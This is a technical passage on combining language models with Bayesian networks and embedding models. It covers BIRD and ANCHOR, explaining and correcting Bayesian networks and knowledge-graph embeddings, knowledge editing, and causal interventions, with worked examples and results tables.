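### Building a joint distribution from answers

We can use the chain rule to get a coherent joint distribution from a language model. We put the events in a fixed order and ask the model for the probability of each event given the values of all the earlier ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, these answers define a joint distribution over all possible worlds. For 30 events, computing the probability of one world takes 30 questions.

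Finding the probability of the last event alone is much harder, because an exact answer again requires a sum of about 537 million terms. Asking the model about the last event directly takes one question, but the answer may not match the sum. We could instead estimate the probability by sampling worlds, drawing one event after another. Sampling 10,000 worlds takes about 300,000 model runs and gives a standard error of at most 0.005. If the observed events are improbable, sampling has the same problem as in a Bayesian network. Changing the order of the events may also change the joint distribution.

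### BIRD: a small network for each decision

Another option is to use the language model to build a small Bayesian network, and to compute the answer from that. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, designed such a system for choices between two outcomes, such as whether or not to build a charging station at a certain location. It works as follows:

1. The language model describes situations that would make each outcome more likely, and summarises them as factors with a few possible values, such as heavy or light traffic.
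2. It labels each value by the outcome it supports. The system drops factors that make no difference.
3. The system draws 128 random combinations of values for all the factors. The language model rates the outcome for each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
4. An optimiser finds one probability for each factor value, so that a fixed formula comes as close as possible to these ratings.
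5. For a particular location, the language model decides which factor values the description implies. The system treats all values of the remaining factors as equally likely and averages over their combinations.

If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities for the chosen values, the formula is

P(outcome) = p₁ × … × pₙ / [p₁ × … × pₙ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)].

Suppose heavy traffic has the value 0.8, a nearby power line 0.7 and a distant one 0.2. With heavy traffic and a nearby line, the formula gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. With a distant line it gives 0.50. If the description mentions only the heavy traffic, the answer is the average of these two results, 0.70.

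The formula has the same purpose as the noisy-OR tables in QMR-DT. A table for ten factors with two values each would have 1,024 rows, but the formula needs only 20 numbers.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on 350 pairs of conditions, with both conditions in each pair supporting the same outcome. People judged which condition supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. The models had to give each condition a probability without seeing the other. The scores are F1, averaged over the three possible judgements.

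| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, stated probabilities | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, stated after reasoning | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, stated after reasoning | 0.29 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 reached 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to pick one, so its main difficulty was giving separate numbers that were comparable. A shared network helps to provide this consistency.

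BIRD's advantage was much smaller when it only had to choose the right outcome. With Llama 3.1, it was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than reasoning alone on three data sets. With the older Llama 2, it was worse on two of the three. The tests left out every case in which the description matched none of the factors and BIRD answered "unknown". Because the main test compared probabilities with human preferences instead of observed frequencies, it does not show that outcomes given a probability of 0.7 occur 70 per cent of the time.

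### The old costs in new places

BIRD's last step sums over combinations of factor values. With ten unknown factors of two values each, the sum has 1,024 terms, but with 30 it has about 1.07 billion. Using fewer factors keeps the sum small but makes "unknown" answers more common.

Factors are also less likely to be independent as more are added. Suppose "the site is on a busy highway" and "many cars pass the site" both have the value 0.8. BIRD's formula combines these values into 0.94, although the second factor adds almost no information to the first.

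*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to solve both problems. The system generates many more factors, groups them by meaning, and searches the groups for the factors that apply to a given case. A language model then proposes hidden variables, such as "traffic", that explain why some factors occur together. In the resulting Bayesian network, arrows run from the outcome to the hidden variables and from each hidden variable to its factors.

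Suppose "traffic" is high with probability 0.8 if the station is a good idea and 0.3 if it is not. Each of the two factors has probability 0.8 when traffic is high and 0.2 when it is low. If the station has a 0.5 probability of being a good idea at first, observing one factor raises that to 0.64, and observing both raises it to 0.70. The hidden variable "traffic" keeps the system from counting the same evidence twice.

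Each factor has only one hidden parent, so the graph is a tree and variable elimination is fast. If factors could belong to several groups, the treewidth could grow. The final answer is a weighted average of the results from this network and a simpler one that treats the factors as independent. Qiu and colleagues report that this method gives far fewer "unknown" answers and more reliable probabilities than asking a language model directly. But the numbers in the network still come from a language model, and exact inference does not correct errors in them.

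Language models can also help to build ordinary Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) gets an entire graph from a single query, even without data, and can then refine it using scores such as BIC. The search among all possible graphs therefore doesn't start from nothing, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. *LLM-BI* (2025) translates beliefs in ordinary language into a Bayesian model. It also describes other work in which a language model fills in the probability tables of a given graph, though these tables still double in size with each additional parent.

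The difficulty of searching for a structure also arises in explaining sequences of events. In *Latent Logic Tree Extraction for Event Sequence Explanation from LLMs*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose trees of rules, such as "someone puts an object into a box after opening the box and picking up the object". Calculating the probability of each tree given the observed events would require summing over all possible trees, which is intractable, so they trained a neural network to sample trees roughly in proportion to their probability. They report that their system predicted the next event about 20 per cent better than the best earlier neural models.

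Using small networks also guarantees coherence only within each network. BIRD builds a new network for each scenario, so a network about charging stations and another about electricity demand could both include "sales of electric cars double" but give it different probabilities. Merging the networks would remove the inconsistency, but each shared event could add connections that raise the treewidth.

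## What can be read, explained and corrected in each kind of model

Systems such as BIRD build a Bayesian network partly so that people can check where an answer came from. How much a person can check depends on the model and on whether they want to read one part of it, explain an answer or correct a mistake.

Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, gives a small network with invented medical numbers that is useful for comparing these tasks.

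| Event | Parents | Probability that the event is true |
|---|---|---|
| Metastatic cancer | none | 0.20 |
| Paget's disease (a bone disorder) | none | 0.10 |
| Brain tumour | Cancer | 0.20 with cancer; 0.05 without |
| High blood calcium | Cancer, Paget's | 0.95 with both; 0.80 with cancer only; 0.70 with Paget's only; 0.20 with neither |
| Severe headaches | Tumour | 0.70 with a tumour; 0.30 without |
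| Impaired memory | Tumour | 0.50 with a tumour; 0.30 without |
| Positive brain scan | Tumour, Calcium | 0.90 with both; 0.80 with tumour only; 0.10 with calcium only; 0.05 with neither |

### Reading one part of a model

No arrow runs from cancer to headaches. The probability of severe headaches is 0.38 with cancer and 0.32 without it, but once we know there is a tumour, it is 0.70 in both cases. A reader can see this independence from the missing arrow, without any calculation. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that missing arrows carry information about how events are related, just as arrows do.

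A weight in a Markov logic network is harder to read, because the probability it corresponds to depends on the other rules. In the smoking example, a weight of 1.5 gave a smoker a 0.82 probability of cancer. If we add a second rule, "x has cancer", with weight −1, the probability falls to 0.62, although the first weight is still 1.5.

The entries of an embedding usually have no meaning. If we rotate every vector in the earlier TransE example by 90 degrees, Paris moves from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), "capital of" from (2, −1) to (1, 2), and France from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). Paris plus "capital of" still gives France, and all distances stay the same, so no prediction changes even though the first entry for Paris has changed from 1 to −2.

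Some researchers try to give the entries a meaning. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes embeddings in which each entry is the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the text is about sports. These do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary embeddings, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit every text. Another method uses separate parts of the vector for separate aspects of meaning. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity score of 0.76, and shows that the shared concepts raise the score while the difference between "two" and "three" lowers it.

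Boxes are partly readable, because one box inside another means that the first event implies the second. But training may put a box in the wrong place, as when the WordNet-style model gave a cactus only a 0.78 probability of being a plant. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) tested whether embedding models can distinguish statements that follow from a knowledge base, contradict it or are left open by it. None of the models, including those designed to represent logic geometrically, met all four of the paper's criteria, and accurate ranking did not guarantee that a model was consistent with the logic.

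### Tracing a diagnosis to its findings

Suppose a patient has severe headaches, impaired memory and a positive scan. We can add these findings one at a time and see how each changes the odds of a tumour.

| Finding added | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.08 |
| Severe headaches | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| Impaired memory | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| Positive scan | 12.7 | 0.81 |

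The scan contributed most. The three factors are the same in any order because these findings are independent once we know whether there is a tumour. With other findings, one finding's factor can depend on another. For example, the scan multiplies the odds by 9 if we know the patient's calcium is high and by 16 if we know it is normal, because high calcium makes a false positive more likely.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that follows such effects along the arrows and describes each step in words. The adverb depends on the change in log odds, such as "strongly" for a change above 1 and "moderately" for one above 0.5. On that scale, using natural logarithms, the scan is strong evidence of a tumour and the other two findings are moderate evidence.

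They compared the method with an older text explanation and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed. They recruited 25 people from their professional network in computer science and engineering, and excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the change.

| Explanation | Helped understanding | Easy to follow | Votes for most helpful |
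|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 4.10 | 3.83 | 27 |
| Plain statement | 3.24 | 3.63 | 9 |
| Older text method | 3.15 | 2.93 | 5 |

The new method's advantage in understanding was statistically significant, but it was not significantly easier to follow than the plain statement. The study measured whether people felt they understood and did not test whether they could predict what the network would do with another patient. The participants were not doctors, and the network had only eight events. Even for small networks, people may need instructions to read the explanations. A survey in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) compared four styles of explanation and had to include guidance on how to read parts of them.

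Larger networks are much harder to explain. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their method for networks of around 20 events with a treewidth of 2, because its running time rises steeply beyond that. In QMR-DT, a difficult case with 36 positive findings would involve about 360 arrows, and no one could keep track of how they all interact. A physician can still check any single arrow and notice when leaving out an arrow between two diseases is medically wrong.

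Another kind of explanation is the most probable combination of causes. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proved that finding this combination is NP-hard, and Kwisthout reports that finding a "good enough" one is also NP-hard under any reasonable definition of "good enough". The search takes more work if the explanation covers only some of the unobserved events. To find the most probable combination of cancer and Paget's disease in the example, we have to sum over tumour and calcium for each combination.

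### Finding the facts behind a predicted link

Most methods for explaining an embedding model's prediction look for the training facts that made it possible. The model has no arrows to follow from evidence to answer. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) points out that identifying the vector entries that most affected a score would not help a person much either.

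Removing a fact and retraining the model shows whether a prediction depends on that fact, but doing this for every candidate fact would take too long. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, which estimates the change in the prediction without retraining. CRIAGE considers only facts with the same object as the prediction, and assumes that removing one of them changes only the object's vector. It uses the slope and curvature of the function that training minimises to estimate how far that vector would move. In one example, the prediction that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria depended most on the recorded fact that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father.

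A single fact is often not enough to explain a prediction. One model predicted that the town of Penarth is in Wales, and older methods explained this by the fact that Penarth is in South Wales. Removing that fact and retraining the model left the prediction unchanged, because the graph also places Penarth in Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan. Kelpie, a system by Rossi and colleagues, found all three facts, and removing them together changed the prediction. To save time, Kelpie trains only a copy of one entity's vector during its search and keeps the rest of the model fixed.

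Kelpie looks for two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts whose removal changes the top answer. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that produces the same answer when added to other entities. For instance, adding "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping's facts might be enough to make a model predict that he is American.

Researchers test a necessary explanation by removing its facts and fully retraining the model. The table shows how often this changed a correct top answer from ComplEx on FB15k-237. The 2025 results come from *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues).

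| Method | Facts removed per prediction | Changed, 2022 test (100 predictions) | Changed, 2025 test (50 predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | about 4 | 59% | 28% |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 44% | 22% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 34% | 20% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 9% | 4% |

In the 2025 test, 72 per cent of the explanations Kelpie presented as necessary were not, since the model gave the same answer without them. The 2022 test removed the facts for all 100 predictions before retraining, so some answers may have changed because of facts removed for other predictions. Kelpie also removes more facts than the other methods. Lonardi and colleagues argue that researchers should always report an explanation's length along with its effect.

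Even an explanation that passes this test may not make sense to a person. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2026) observe that the facts given as an explanation often do not clearly imply the prediction. *eXpath* (Shi, Sun and Tong, 2024) addresses this problem by looking for facts that lie on a path between the two entities in the prediction. For example, it explained why a model predicted a solvent for a material by pointing to another material that appeared in the same paper and used the same solvent. Shi, Sun and Tong report explanations about 20 per cent better on two measures than those of the best earlier method.

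Another test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer. In *GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025), a language model stands in for the person, and an explanation scores 1 if the language model guesses correctly only with it, −1 if it guesses correctly only without it, and 0 otherwise. *LP-DIXIT* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the language model's judgements broadly agreed with those of real users, and that explanations with a single fact worked best. In the retraining test, by contrast, Kelpie's longer explanations do better. Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, asked people to judge explanations, and they found the researchers' new ones more plausible than earlier ones. Plausibility is a weaker test than prediction, because a plausible explanation may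 have nothing to do with how the model works.

### Correcting one number or one fact

Suppose new research shows that only half of patients with brain tumours have severe headaches. In the network, we change this probability from 0.70 to 0.50 and leave the other tables alone. The probability of a tumour for the patient with all three findings falls from 0.81 to 0.75. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has headaches, the probability of a tumour stays the same. Changing the probability of metastatic cancer would affect more events, but the other tables determine by how much. In a network as large as QMR-DT, these amounts may be too hard to compute exactly.

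Correcting a Markov logic network has less obvious effects. Raising the weight of the smoking rule from 1.5 to 3 increases a smoker's probability of cancer from 0.82 to 0.95, but it also lowers the probability that a person smokes from 0.38 to 0.34.

We can correct an embedding model by retraining it on corrected data or by editing its vectors directly. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that ranks "chemist" too low among Marie Curie's occupations. Moving the vector for "chemist" can fix this, but the model uses the same vector to rank everyone else's occupations.

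Suppose, in a model with dot-product scores, the question about Curie has the vector (1, 2) and the one about Einstein has (2, 1). Adding (0.2, 0.4) to the vector for "chemist" raises its score by 1 for Curie, but also by 0.8 for Einstein. Adding (−1/3, 2/3) instead raises it by 1 for Curie and leaves Einstein's unchanged. If the score for a third person, whose question has the vector (1, 1), must also stay the same, no edit to "chemist" can raise Curie's score, because only (0, 0) leaves the other two unchanged.

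Longer vectors leave more room for corrections, but a relation may have thousands of answers to protect. With 256 entries per vector, 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts left no room. Lai and colleagues tried to move 1,000 true facts per model into the top ten on FB15k-237, using ComplEx and a simpler model, DistMult. They then counted how many other correct answers for the same relation dropped out of the top ten.

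| Type of edit | Fact reached the top ten | Reached it and displaced no correct answer | Average number displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works | 100% | 23% | 14 to 15 |
| Penalty for changing known facts about the edited answer | 89–90% | 36–38% | 3.0 to 3.4 |
| Partial protection of other questions | 90–91% | 33–35% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Full protection of other questions | 1.3–1.4% | 1.3–1.4% | 0 |

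Some displacement is unavoidable when many correct answers compete for ten places. If the ranking ignores other correct answers, the smallest change succeeds without damage in about 55 per cent of cases instead of 23. The study covers only true facts that ranked too low, so it does not show the effect of trying to remove a false one.

Edits can also change too little. *K-Edit* (2025) notes that updating a link in an explicit knowledge graph also updates every chain of facts that uses it. Language models do not work this way. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then give the new answer for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded, but should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

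*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 such changes. All three scored zero on questions like the one about the record label's founder, and between 0.19 and 0.26 out of 1 on other logical consequences. On questions about unrelated facts, such as Prince's mother, they scored between 0.22 and 0.60.

### Observing and intervening

A doctor may want to know what a treatment would do, which is different from what a test result indicates. In the brain tumour network, observing a normal calcium level lowers the probability of metastatic cancer from 0.20 to 0.06. A drug that brings calcium down to normal does not cure the cancer, so the probability should stay at 0.20.

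A Bayesian network can give the second answer if its arrows represent direct causes, which is how Nielsen and Pellet (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, define a causal network. To represent an intervention, we delete the table of the event that we control, set the event to the chosen value and keep all the other tables:

P(world after setting X) = the product of every event's table except X's.

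Deleting the calcium table removes the arrows from cancer and Paget's disease to calcium, so the calcium level no longer gives any information about either disease. The calcium level still affects the scan because the arrow from calcium to the scan remains.

Box models and link-scoring models have no such table to delete. A box model can give the probability of cancer among people with normal calcium, but it cannot represent the difference between measuring calcium and changing it. The training facts that explain a predicted link do not show the effect of such a change either. Lonardi and colleagues warn that if adding a drug interaction to the data raises a treatment's score, this does not mean that the treatment works better, and that only an experiment can establish whether it does.

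An ordinary Bayesian network is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention, because its arrows may point the wrong way. With only cancer and calcium, data cannot settle the arrow's direction, as in the earlier two-event example from structure learning. But if we set calcium to normal, the probability of cancer is 0.06 in a network with the arrow from calcium to cancer and 0.20 in one with the arrow reversed. Choosing between them takes an experiment, medical knowledge or further assumptions about how the data arose.
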